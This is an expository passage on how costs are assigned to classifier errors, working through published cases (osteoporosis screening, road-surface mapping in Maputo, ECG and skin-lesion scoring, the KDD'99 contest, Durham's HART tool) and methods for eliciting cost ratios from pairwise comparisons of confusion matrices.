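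*Cost-utility analysis of deep learning-based opportunistic osteoporosis screening using chest radiographs* (Shi, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) includes health effects and covers a much longer period. The screening program looks for osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones, in chest X-rays taken for other reasons. A positive result leads to a bone scan, and women whose scan confirms the disease receive drugs. The researchers simulate 50-year-old women in Taiwan for 50 years, with yearly chances of fractures and death, and add up costs and QALYs. They compare 371 settings of the program, with different balances of missed cases and false alarms, and value a QALY at $39,492, Taiwan's economic output per person.

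The setting the study reports as best misses 48 cases per 1,000 women, up from 26 at the starting setting. That choice seems inconsistent with the study's own inputs. The reported best setting avoids about 52 needless scans per 1,000 women, which saves only about $1,000 at $19.35 per scan, while 22 more women go untreated. The QALY totals also look wrong. The study reports 26.99 QALYs per screened woman after discounting future years at 3%, but 50 years of perfect health would come to at most 26.5. The study is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to the right setting.

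It also shows how much the cost of an error depends on what people do after a correct label. In a trial of the program, only 14.6% of patients with a positive result had the scan, and another Taiwanese estimate suggests that 28.7% of those with confirmed osteoporosis start treatment. With both rates in the model, screening costs $164,053 per QALY instead of $21,827 and is no longer cost-effective by the researchers' standard. A miss deprives a woman of treatment only if she would otherwise have had the scan and taken the drugs, which at these rates happens in about 4% of cases. Low attendance also lowers the cost of false alarms, because most of them never lead to a scan. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm therefore falls only to about 29% of its original value, and it falls because many women whose scan confirms osteoporosis don't start treatment.

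### Roads in Greater Maputo

Designers outside finance and medicine often have much less to measure. *Monitoring road infrastructures from satellite images in Greater Maputo* (Burzacchi, Landrò and Vantini, 2024) presents a classifier that labels roads in the capital region of Mozambique as paved or unpaved, to help plan public transport. It compares a road's colours with those of roads whose surface is known and counts how many of the five most similar are paved.

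The researchers considered how each error would affect travellers through delays, wear on vehicles and accidents. A driver who expects a paved road and finds a dirt track may damage the car or have to turn back, since more than half of the unpaved roads in sub-Saharan Africa are impassable. Labelling a paved road as unpaved keeps drivers off a good road and adds traffic to others, which the researchers considered less serious. They also allowed the answer "uncertain", after which an employee labels the road by hand. They gave this answer a lower cost than either error, because somebody has to discover an error before correcting it, while an uncertain road only needs to be labelled.

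| Prediction | Road is unpaved | Road is paved |
|---|---|---|
| "Paved" | 2.5 | 0 |
| "Unpaved" | 0 | 2 |
| "Uncertain" | 1 | 1 |

The researchers ranked these costs by tracing the consequences, but domain experts supplied the amounts. The researchers report no repair bills, hours of delay or wages as a basis for those amounts.

With these costs, "uncertain" is the best answer only when the probability q that a road is unpaved is between 40% and 50%. "Uncertain" always costs 1, while "paved" has an expected cost of 2.5q and "unpaved" one of 2(1 − q), and both are above 1 only in that range. Burzacchi and colleagues used "uncertain" for roads with two paved neighbours out of five. In their test set, 31 of the 54 such roads (57%) were unpaved. Calling them all unpaved would be wrong for the 23 paved roads and cost 23 × 2 = 46, while calling them all uncertain costs 54.

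They reached the wrong answer because their totals swap the costs of 2.5 and 2. With the costs as stated, a classifier that never answers "uncertain" has a total cost of 181 on the test roads, compared with 189 for the one they chose. But if labelling a road by hand cost 0.8 instead of 1, it would be worth doing for all 110 roads with two or three paved neighbours.

Hand labelling is easy to price in wages but harder to compare with the other entries in the matrix, because the project pays for it once, while a wrong label can affect every driver who uses the map. An error on a main road should therefore cost more than one on a quiet residential street. A fuller calculation would need traffic counts and a separate cost for each road.

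### The judgements inside the unit

QALYs and dollar figures both already reflect people's values, so calculations that use them are not pure measurement. The quality weights in QALYs come from surveys of the public, according to the *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) from NICE, which recommends treatments to England's health service. Patients report how well they can move about, wash and dress, and carry on their usual activities, and how much pain or anxiety they have. A formula turns their answers into one number, and researchers derive that formula from the choices members of the public make between states of health.

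The British weights NICE has been using date from the early 1990s. In April 2026 it proposed replacing them, after testing the new weights on 39 past decisions about medicines. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for drugs that relieve other conditions, such as migraine, without lengthening life. If the cost of treatment stays the same, a 59% rise means the same relief counts for about 37% fewer QALYs. Anyone who had derived the cost of a missed migraine from the old weights would have to cut it by roughly that much.

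The price of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a political decision. In 2026 the British government raised the standard range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, which NICE says is meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000. The same loss of health can therefore be worth several times as much in one cost matrix as in another.

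A designer can put off choosing an exchange rate between different kinds of cost by recording each kind separately. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) does this for a program that predicts which heart-failure patients will die. It gives each kind of outcome a quality-of-life cost and a healthcare cost, and charts both at every threshold. But the chart also shows a net cost, which is the sum of the two, and adding them requires an exchange rate.

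Tracing a cost to its consequences makes the judgement behind it easier to examine. A doctor who puts the cost ratio at 20 may be combining a guess about survival with a view about the value of life. If the doctor gives a separate figure for each, other people can check the survival rate against data and argue about the value openly.

### Losses that are hard to trace

A very rare disaster can dominate an entry without appearing in the data. A bank that refuses a legitimate payment may leave someone without urgently needed medicine. If this causes a loss of $1 million and happens once in a million refusals, it adds $1 to Elkan's $20. If it happens once in 10,000, it adds $100, and the threshold for a $1,000 payment rises from 4% to 12%. A bank that followed up 30,000 refusals and found no such case could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one in 10,000. To show that it was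 below one in a million, the bank would have to follow up three million refusals and again find no cases.

Harm to outsiders is easy to leave out even when somebody could measure it. If shops had to bear the losses from card fraud, a bank that counted only its own money would enter almost no cost for approving a fraudulent payment, although the thief would take just as much. Health economics has a similar gap. A review cited by NICE found that only 4% of the appraisals in NICE's standard programme up to 2022 counted carers' quality of life.

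An insult may have no later consequence to trace. After the Google Photos error, an accountant could have added up lost users, staff time and bad publicity, but those were Google's losses, not Alciné's. The questionnaire behind QALYs would register his injury only if it made him anxious or depressed, or got in the way of his daily life. Yet being called a gorilla is degrading even for someone who shrugs it off, and the label would have been just as offensive if no newspaper had written about it. A designer can still enter a large number for such an error, but has to base it on a judgement about the act itself.

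Costs can also change because people respond to the system. Elkan's bank approves a $10 payment that has a 39% chance of being fraudulent. Thieves who notice this can split one large theft into many small payments, or use a small one to test a stolen card. Approving a $10 fraud would then cost the bank much more than $10. In medicine, doctors who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, so a correct alarm does less good and a miss costs less. A designer who derived these costs before launch would have to derive them again once thieves and doctors had adapted to the system.

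## Matrices written by experts and officials

People who know the field often fill in a cost matrix with numbers that look about right, and few designers trace every error to its consequences. Several of these matrices are public, and the results published with them show which decisions they favour and how thoroughly anyone checked them.

### Partial credit for similar diagnoses

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In 2020 PhysioNet, which holds a yearly competition in analysing medical recordings, asked teams to write programs that diagnose heart abnormalities from ECGs. Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, describe the scoring. The organisers' cardiologists filled in a matrix of rewards for 27 diagnoses, with 1 for a correct answer and partial credit for a wrong one that carries similar risks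 or leads to similar treatment. This is part of it:

| Prediction | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial flutter | Slow heartbeat | Abnormal Q wave | Normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Atrial flutter | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Slow heartbeat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Normal rhythm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

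Atrial flutter is closely related to atrial fibrillation, and an abnormal Q wave can be a sign of an old heart attack. A program still earns full credit if it confuses the two diagnoses in any of three pairs. The organisers explain in *Labels*, a post on the competition's forum, that the databases they had merged used different terms for the same thing.

Subtracting each reward from 1 turns the table into a cost matrix. Apart from those three pairs, every confusion costs between 0.5 and 0.9, so the worst of these errors is less than twice as bad as the mildest. The matrix is also symmetric. Missing atrial fibrillation costs 0.8, and so does diagnosing it in a healthy person, although the first error can leave a patient at risk of a stroke and the second usually leads to more tests. A program choosing between these two answers therefore has a decision threshold of 50%, the same as if every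 error had the same cost.

The symmetry probably comes from asking how similar two diagnoses are, since similarity is the same in both directions. The printed values, which are rounded to one decimal, closely fit a single scale. With a normal rhythm at 0, a slow heartbeat at 0.04, atrial fibrillation and flutter at 0.26 and an abnormal Q wave at 0.36, the credit for confusing any two of them is 0.5 minus the distance between them. The other diagnoses fit the same pattern to within rounding. Perez Alday and colleagues don't mention such a formula, but if the cardiologists worked this way, they had to judge 27 positions instead of 351 pairs.

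The matrix alone doesn't determine the score, because a recording can have several diagnoses and a program can give several answers. The organisers divide the credit for each recording by the number of different diagnoses in the true labels and the answers combined. If the true diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, a program that answers only "flutter" earns 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and one that gives both answers earns (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If a program gives the two diagnoses equal probability, it would earn 0.625 on average by picking one, so it should name both.

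When the organisers announced the matrix in June 2020, six weeks into the official phase of the competition, they did not claim that the exact weights were "optimal" (PhysioNet Challenge, 2020, *New Challenge scoring function*). Perez Alday and colleagues call the matrix "just one example", because the right values depend on a hospital's patients, resources and preferences. A forum user later found that random answers could outscore a program that always answered "normal". An organiser who signed as Matt replied that naming a similar abnormality is better than missing one. He added that the team had tried random classifiers while designing the score and found that these scored poorly.

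That was a test of the scoring, and the paper reports no comparison of the weights with what happened to patients. Although 217 teams entered, it also doesn't compare programs built for this score with programs built for ordinary accuracy, so the matrix's effect on diagnoses is unknown. *Will Two Do?*, by Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, describes how PhysioNet extended the matrix to 30 diagnoses the next year, again with values from its cardiologists.

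PhysioNet dropped the symmetry in its 2022 competition on heart murmurs. According to *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes one of the entries, recordings with a murmur had a weight of 5, unclear ones 3 and those without a murmur 1, to reflect the high cost of a miss. If the choice is only between "present" and "absent", these weights put the threshold for predicting a murmur at a probability of 1/6, or 17%. A second task in the competition used a cost function modelled on a screening programme, which is closer to deriving the costs from the consequences of each decision.

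### Turning a ranking into numbers

Experts can often rank errors more easily than they can measure them. The organisers of a 1999 contest at KDD, a data-mining conference, used whole numbers from 0 to 4. Programs had to sort connections to a computer network into normal traffic and four kinds of attack: probes, which look for weak points; denial of service, which overloads a machine; user-to-root, in which somebody with an ordinary account takes full control; and remote-to-local, in which an outsider gets in. The data came from a simulated US Air Force network, according to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*. With predictions in the rows, the matrix was:

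| Prediction | Normal | Probe | Denial of service | User-to-root | Remote-to-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Probe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Denial of service | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| User-to-root | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remote-to-local | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neither the task description nor Elkan's (1999) report on the contest, *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, explains these values. They rank missed attacks in a plausible order, but their sizes are odd. Missing an outsider's break-in to a military network counts as only twice as bad as a false alarm about one, so a program using these values should ignore a connection with a 30% chance of being a break-in and a 70% chance of being normal.

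The matrix also makes "probe" a useful hedge, sometimes the best label even for a connection that is certainly not a probe. Suppose a connection has a 40% chance of being normal, a 30% chance of being a denial-of-service attack and a 30% chance of being a remote-to-local attack. The expected cost is 1.8 for "normal", 1.4 for either of the two attack labels and 1.3 for "probe". Choosing "probe" would make sense if it stood for a mild response, such as asking someone to check the connection, but the contest attached no actions to its labels.

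The winning program had an average cost of 0.2331 per connection. Elkan's table of its errors shows that 80% of this came from one cell of the matrix, the cost of 4 for calling a remote-to-local attack normal. The program made this error on 14,527 of the 16,189 remote-to-local attacks. Such attacks made up 0.23% of the training data but 5.2% of the test data, and some types were new. Elkan's formula for adjusting probabilities to a new base rate implies that, even without new types, a connection with a true 50% chance of being such an attack would appear to have a chance of about 4% in the training data. A cost of 4 is far too small to make up for that difference.

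Nobody seems to have checked the matrix against the damage that attacks do. Its exact values mattered little for at least one comparison in the contest. The winner beat a simple program that gave each connection the label of the most similar training example and scored 0.2523. With equal costs the winner would still have beaten it, making 22,680 errors to the simple program's 23,846.

Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020), in *CS-AF*, used a formula to get from a ranking to numbers. CS-AF combines the answers of up to 96 skin-lesion classifiers, and the cost matrix helps to determine how much each one counts. They adopted four principles:

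- All costs are positive.
- A correct label costs less if the disease is more severe.
- The cost of an error depends on how severe the two diseases are relative to each other.
- A correct label never costs more than an error.

After consulting the medical literature, they ranked eight conditions from melanoma down to benign keratosis, a harmless growth, and gave the correct labels costs from 1 to 8 in that order. If d is the cost of the correct label for a disease, mistaking disease i for disease j costs (d_j / d_i)². Calling a melanoma a benign keratosis therefore costs (8/1)² = 64, and the opposite error costs 1/64. Finally, they stretched the costs of errors to run from 16 to 200 and rounded them. For four of the eight conditions, the formula gives:

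| Prediction | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 42 | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Mole | 62 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Benign keratosis | 200 | 36 | 27 | 8 |

The cost of calling a melanoma a benign keratosis is more than three times the cost of calling it a mole, although a patient given either label may go home with an untreated cancer. Under the expected-cost rule, a lesion with a 10% chance of being a melanoma should be labelled "mole" if the only other possibility is a mole, but "melanoma" if the only other possibility is a benign keratosis. This difference comes entirely from ranking one harmless condition above another. Moles also rank above actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer, so mistaking a mole for an actinic keratosis has a slightly higher cost than the reverse.

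Zhuang and colleagues then made a second matrix by reversing the ranking, so that melanoma was the least severe condition. With the first matrix, their system recognised more of the cancers and fewer of the benign conditions than with the second. Each version of the system also had the lowest total cost when measured by its own matrix. This shows that the software follows whatever matrix it is given, even one no doctor would accept. Zhuang and colleagues describe both matrices as examples for their experiments and leave better ones to people with more expertise.

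### A reward table from dermatologists

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, measured how a table of values set by experts changed a classifier's diagnoses. The classifier had been trained on 10,015 images of seven skin conditions. Three dermatologists from the research team agreed on a table of rewards for correct diagnoses and penalties for wrong ones, which varied with the type of cancer. A second network took the classifier's probabilities and image features and learned by trial and error to predict the reward for each possible diagnosis. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward amounts to the expected-cost rule, with rewards in place of costs.

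On 1,511 new images, the share of melanomas that the system recognised rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, or from about 105 to 136 out of 171. Most of the gain came from melanomas that the first classifier had classified as moles. For basal cell carcinoma, the share rose from about 79% to 87%. The reported average accuracy, which seems to be an average over the seven conditions, rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. The total number of wrong diagnoses rose from 298 to 333, but fewer of them were missed melanomas.

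The researchers also tested the system with 89 dermatologists, who diagnosed each image first on their own and then with probabilities from one of the two models.

| | Alone | With the first classifier | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best choice of treatment | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

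These gains may be smaller in a clinic. Two of every ten test images were melanomas, and a model that leans towards melanoma looks better when melanomas are more common. The second model's displayed "probabilities" also include the penalties, so they no longer estimate how often similar lesions are melanomas. A dermatologist who reads 30% as the chance of melanoma, and then allows for how dangerous melanoma is, counts the danger twice.

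For a comparison with simpler methods, ten outside experts supplied their own reward tables and the probabilities at which they would act. When the only options were to remove a lesion or dismiss it, acting on the most probable class removed 68.4% of melanomas. The experts' thresholds raised this to 85.4% on average and their rewards raised it to 82.5%, but the difference between thresholds and rewards could be due to chance. When local treatment was added as a third option, the researchers used the median of the experts' values. The first classifier alone led to the wrong treatment for 21.8% of 307 cancers and precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model and 5.2% for the thresholds. Thresholds can also be changed without retraining the model.

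The reward table did better than the thresholds at monitoring people with many moles. Among 524 patients, who had 55 early melanomas between them, the thresholds led to the removal of 14 melanomas. The reward-trained model removed 34 and scheduled another 11 for a later check. It also scheduled 3,045 harmless lesions for checks, so its advantage depends on the small penalty the experts gave to a repeat visit.

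When Barata and colleagues changed the original table, the results stayed much the same or got worse. This suggests that the exact values did not matter much, but nobody compared the penalties with deaths, scars or anxiety. Such tables have not become standard. *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* (2026) also trains a model with rewards, but it gives +1 for any correct diagnosis and −1 for any wrong one, so it penalises every error equally.

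### Error ratios chosen by a police force

Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the University of Cambridge. After an arrest, HART forecast whether the suspect would commit a serious offence such as murder or robbery in the next two years (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, explains that HART's 509 decision trees vote on each case. The method lets its builder count some errors more heavily than others, using cost ratios "decided by the organisation". Durham most wanted to avoid giving a low rating to somebody who then committed a serious offence. Urwin calls underrating a suspect a dangerous error and overrating one a cautious error.

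She tested HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013, which its builders had not used. The table is a confusion matrix, in percentages of all cases:

| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 |
| Moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 |
| Low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 |

The "cost ratios" in Urwin's results are ratios between numbers of errors, so they differed between datasets even though the costs had not changed. HART made 1.94 cautious errors for each dangerous one on the data used to build it, and 2.26 on the 2013 cases. For the high-risk class alone, the ratio of false alarms to misses fell from 2.80 to 2.18.

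The ratio of false alarms to misses depends on the cases as well as the costs. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the classifier rates a suspect high-risk when the chance of a serious offence is above 10%. If a hundred suspects each have a 20% chance, it rates them all high, producing about 80 false alarms and no misses. If they each have a 5% chance, it rates them all low, producing about five misses and no false alarms. A police force that asks for two false alarms per miss therefore hasn't specified how much worse a miss is.

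Urwin stresses that only 2% of suspects with a low forecast went on to a serious offence. But HART rated 41% of all suspects who committed a serious offence as moderate, the rating that mattered most in practice. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. On the 2013 figures, HART would have given a moderate rating to about 730 cases that ended in a serious offence. It would have given a high rating to another 1,490 that led only to lesser offences, making those suspects ineligible for Checkpoint. Urwin treats both errors as milder because the forecast was only one step out, but the size of an error matters less than whether it changes what happens to the suspect.

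The outcomes in the column headings also need careful definition. Urwin examined three cases in which HART forecast low risk and a "serious offence" followed. Police took no further action in two of them, and a court acquitted the suspect in the third. If an arrest is enough to count as a serious offence, the cell with the highest cost includes people who may have committed no offence.

In a separate exercise, custody officers forecast the outcome of 888 cases without seeing HART's forecasts. They rated 6% of suspects as high risk, while HART rated 15% that way. The difference may partly reflect costs rather than facts, because officers were asked what they thought would happen, while HART's forecasts were already weighted towards caution. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART did slightly better than officers in a two-year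 pilot, but this comparison measured accuracy and did not test the choice of cost ratios. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and one of HART's builders, published a checklist under which police forces are asked to justify any precautionary approach to misses. Durham stopped using HART in 2021 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly supervised, according to the campaign group Fair Trials.

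### Choices for the writer of a table

Small whole numbers are easy to discuss, but they limit what a matrix can express. If the costs of errors run from 1 to 4, no threshold between two classes can be below 20%, which is far too high for anyone who wants to act on a 1% chance of melanoma. A wider range doesn't make the numbers more precise, as with the 62 and the 200 in CS-AF. Whoever writes a matrix can catch many mistakes by turning each pair of entries into a threshold and asking an expert whether they would act at that probability. The KDD organisers might have changed their cost of 4 if somebody had asked whether they would ignore a 30% chance of a break-in.

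A symmetric table halves the number of costs to set, and is reasonable if confusing two classes does about the same harm in both directions. If the harms differ, the person writing the table can keep the similarity scores and multiply the column for a dangerous class. For example, tripling the costs in PhysioNet's atrial fibrillation column would lower the probability at which a classifier should choose atrial fibrillation over a normal rhythm from 50% to 25%.

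Zeros on the diagonal are the safest default. CS-AF needs positive entries there only because it multiplies its cost matrix by a confusion matrix, and a zero would remove the correct answers from the result. In a reward table, an expert who gives +5 for finding a melanoma and −5 for missing it has set the cost of a miss at 10, and may have counted the same harm twice.

When several people propose cost matrices, someone has to combine their numbers. The three dermatologists in Barata and colleagues' study reached a consensus, which hides any disagreement, and the researchers took medians of the ten outside experts' costs. Medians can mislead if people use different scales. Suppose three experts give a missed melanoma costs of 100, 20 and 10, and a needless operation costs of 10, 2 and 5. The first two experts both have a cost ratio of 10, but the medians are 20 and 5, a ratio of only 4. Rescaling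 each matrix so that a needless operation costs 1 before taking medians gives a ratio of 10.

It also matters who sets the values. In these matrices, cardiologists, dermatologists, contest organisers, researchers and police set them all, rather than the patients and suspects who would bear the errors. Barata and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that doctors and patients write reward tables together.

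## Learning costs from comparisons between classifiers

A doctor who cannot say how costly a missed cancer is may still be able to choose between two diagnostic programs after seeing how often each makes each kind of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, called metric elicitation, for working out her costs from a series of such choices. An algorithm shows a person two confusion matrices at a time, records which one the person prefers, and searches for the costs that explain the answers. The method uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale.

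### The linear metric and the achievable tables

A metric is a formula that turns a confusion matrix into a single score. The basic method assumes a linear metric, in which each kind of error has a fixed cost and the score depends only on the total. With two classes, and with FN and FP as the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the total is

FN × (share of cases that are misses) + FP × (share of cases that are false alarms).

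A linear metric cannot represent some reasonable preferences, such as those of a doctor who rejects any program that misses more than five cancers a year, however few false alarms it raises.

The algorithm only shows achievable confusion matrices, meaning tables that some classifier could produce on the data. The set of these tables is convex, because choosing between two classifiers by coin toss gives, on average, the table halfway between theirs. With two classes, the best tables lie along one edge of the set, and each comes from a classifier that predicts "positive" above some decision threshold. Moving along the edge trades misses for false alarms. For a person with a linear metric, one point on the edge is best, and the tables get steadily worse on either side of it. That point has the threshold FP / (FP + FN), where FP and FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, so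 finding the person's favourite table also gives her cost ratio.

### A search for one cost ratio

Suppose 3,200 patients take a test, half of them have cancer, and a classifier gives them calibrated probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A doctor thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but can't say so. The algorithm starts with five evenly spaced thresholds. She sees only the two middle columns of this table:

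| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 25% | 100 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 900 | 100 | 3,700 |
| 100% | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |

She answers four questions, one for each pair of neighbouring rows. She prefers 25% to both 0% and 50%, so her best threshold must lie between those two, and the algorithm discards everything above 50%. It then divides the remaining range into quarters, and she answers four more questions. This time she prefers 25% to both 12.5% and 37.5%, which become the new limits. After five rounds and 20 questions, the range runs from 18.75% to 21.9%. Its midpoint is 20.3%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.9.

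The last questions compare tables that are almost equally good. In one, the doctor chooses between 56 missed cancers with 1,056 false alarms and 66 missed cancers with 1,016 false alarms. She considers ten extra misses about as bad as 40 extra false alarms, so she has to guess, but a wrong guess would only change the final ratio from 3.9 to 4.3. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the search tolerates errors that occur only when two tables are about equally good. A mistake in an early round has a larger effect. If she had misread the first tables and preferred 50% to 25%, the algorithm would have discarded everything below 25% and ended at a ratio of 2.8, even if all her later answers were correct.

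The example also shows that each comparison tests how many false alarms a person considers as bad as one miss. Moving from the 25% row to the 50% row adds 300 misses and removes 500 false alarms, so anyone who refuses the move must consider a miss more than 5/3 times as bad as a false alarm. With a linear metric, one well-chosen pair of tables can halve the range, so five questions would narrow it as much as 20 do now. The algorithm asks four per round because it must also work for nonlinear metrics such as the F-measure, a common score that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.

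### More than two classes

With K classes, a confusion matrix has q = K² − K error entries, and a linear metric assigns a cost to each. Only the costs' relative sizes matter, so there are q − 1 numbers to learn. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, by Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, extended the search to this case.

They treat each table as a point in a space with q dimensions. The edge of the achievable set can now have flat parts, where many tables tie for best, so they search inside the set instead. They start from the table of a program that guesses all classes equally often, and draw a sphere around it that is small enough for some classifier to produce every table on it. On a sphere, the best table lies in a direction that depends only on the costs:

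best table = centre − λ · a,

where λ is the radius and a is the list of costs, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A point on this sphere has q − 1 angles, much as a point on the Earth has a latitude and a longitude. The algorithm searches for the best value of one angle by repeated halving while it holds the others fixed, then moves on to the next. After the last angle it starts again, because the best value of each can depend on the others.

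Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, his doctoral thesis, gives the number of questions as

16 · (q − 1) · log₂(π / 2ε).

Here ε is the tolerance, the width in radians at which the search for an angle stops. The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to shrink a quarter-turn to that width, and the 16 is four questions per halving multiplied by four passes through all the angles. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.01, two passes were enough.

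| Classes | Numbers to learn | Questions, ε = 0.001, four passes | Questions, ε = 0.01, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | about 850 | 320 |
| 4 | 11 | about 1,870 | 704 |
| 10 | 89 | about 15,100 | about 5,700 |

At 20 seconds per question, 850 questions take nearly five hours and 15,100 take 84 hours. Better questions could reduce these numbers, but each answer is a choice between two options, so it can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Estimating 89 angles to a tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes at least 945 answers, even if the person answering makes no mistakes.

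The content of the tables is a bigger problem than their number. The sphere surrounds a program that guesses at random, so every table on it describes a bad classifier. With three equally common classes, the sphere's radius can be at most 0.079, and every table on it shows at least 47% of cases classified wrongly, however good the real classifier is. With ten classes, at least 87% are wrong. A ten-class table for 1,000 cases would have 90 entries for errors, each between about 7 and 10, and the doctor would have to say which of two such tables she prefers. Near the end of a search with a tolerance of 0.001, even the three-class tables would differ by at most three cases in 100,000.

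### Cheaper versions

Hiranandani and colleagues also give a shorter procedure for what they call a diagonal metric, which has one weight per class and rewards only correct predictions. It compares the first class with each of the others in turn, using classifiers that predict only those two. For K classes and a tolerance of ε, this takes 4(K − 1) · log₂(1/ε) questions, with the logarithm rounded up. At a tolerance of 0.01, that is 56 questions for three classes and 252 for ten.

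The saving comes from assuming that all errors in a column of the cost matrix are equally bad. In the lesion example from the first section, a diagonal metric would assign the same cost to calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma as to calling it a mole. It also could not express what went wrong at Google Photos, because it would assign the same cost to any wrong label on a photo of a person, whether "gorilla" or "statue". The diagonal version suits tasks where the harm comes from missing a class, regardless of which wrong label the program gives.

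With a linear metric, the algorithm could also ask about two errors at a time instead of whole tables, for instance whether ten more melanomas labelled as moles would be worse than 200 more moles labelled as melanomas. If a cost ratio lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000, six such questions are enough to estimate it to within about 6%. Three classes would then need 30 questions and ten classes would need 534, each containing only two numbers. However, the person would no longer judge whole classifiers that somebody could build and show to her, which Hiranandani and colleagues wanted to keep possible. If every cost is measured against the same reference error, misjudging that error would also distort the whole matrix.

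Other extensions make the search longer. Hiranandani adds penalties that a cost matrix cannot express, for unequal error rates between groups such as men and women. With three classes, three groups and a tolerance of 0.001, his procedure takes about 6,000 questions.

### Simulated respondents

Nearly all the evidence for these algorithms comes from simulated respondents, programs that answer every question according to costs the researchers chose in advance. With artificial data, the algorithms recover those costs almost exactly. In one four-class test, an algorithm recovered all 12 costs to within 0.01 using 704 questions.

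The search is less accurate on real data, because a finite set of cases produces only a limited number of different tables, and the search can get stuck at the nearest one. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the diagonal version on 78,823 sensor recordings of vehicles in three classes, using a hundred randomly chosen sets of weights. This version found every weight to within 0.12, but often failed at tolerances between 0.04 and 0.08. An error of 0.12 is large when the three weights add up to 1, since a true weight of 0.20 could come out as 0.32.

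Hiranandani also tested how much the right costs improve a choice between classifiers. For each of four datasets, he ranked 100 classifiers by simulated respondents' metrics, which included penalties for treating groups unequally. The learned metrics reproduced these rankings almost perfectly. Equal weights did worse, and weights in the right order but with random sizes usually fell in between. Experts who can only rank errors therefore still provide useful information, though the sizes of the costs also matter.

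These tests show that the algorithms work if people answer as the theory assumes. The theory allows for wrong answers only when the two tables have nearly the same total cost, but a tired person can also misread a table when the difference is large. For such mistakes, Hiranandani and colleagues suggest repeating each question and taking the majority answer, which would at least triple the number of questions.

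The small spheres also make near-ties more common. For several classes, the guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to √(n/λ), where n is the smallest difference in average cost that a person can judge reliably. With ten equally common classes, λ is at most 0.0033, so n would have to be far smaller than λ for the guarantee to be useful.

### Ten people and a breast-cancer classifier

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test with real people. Their ten participants were aged 25 to 28. Half had no knowledge of machine learning, and half had no knowledge of healthcare. They chose between programs that diagnose breast cancer from nine measurements, using a set of 699 cases.

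A web page showed two confusion matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart with numbers per 100 patients. Participants chose one by clicking the button under it. After some practice questions, they went through the two-class search with a tolerance of 0.05 on the threshold. They then answered 15 more questions on random pairs of matrices, without knowing that the search had ended. The researchers used these answers to check how often the learned costs predicted a participant's choice.

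| Learned cost ratio | Decision threshold | Participants | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 36% | 1 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 1 | 73% |
| 6.1 | 14% | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 7.0 | 12.5% | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 31 | 3% | 2 | 87%, 100% |

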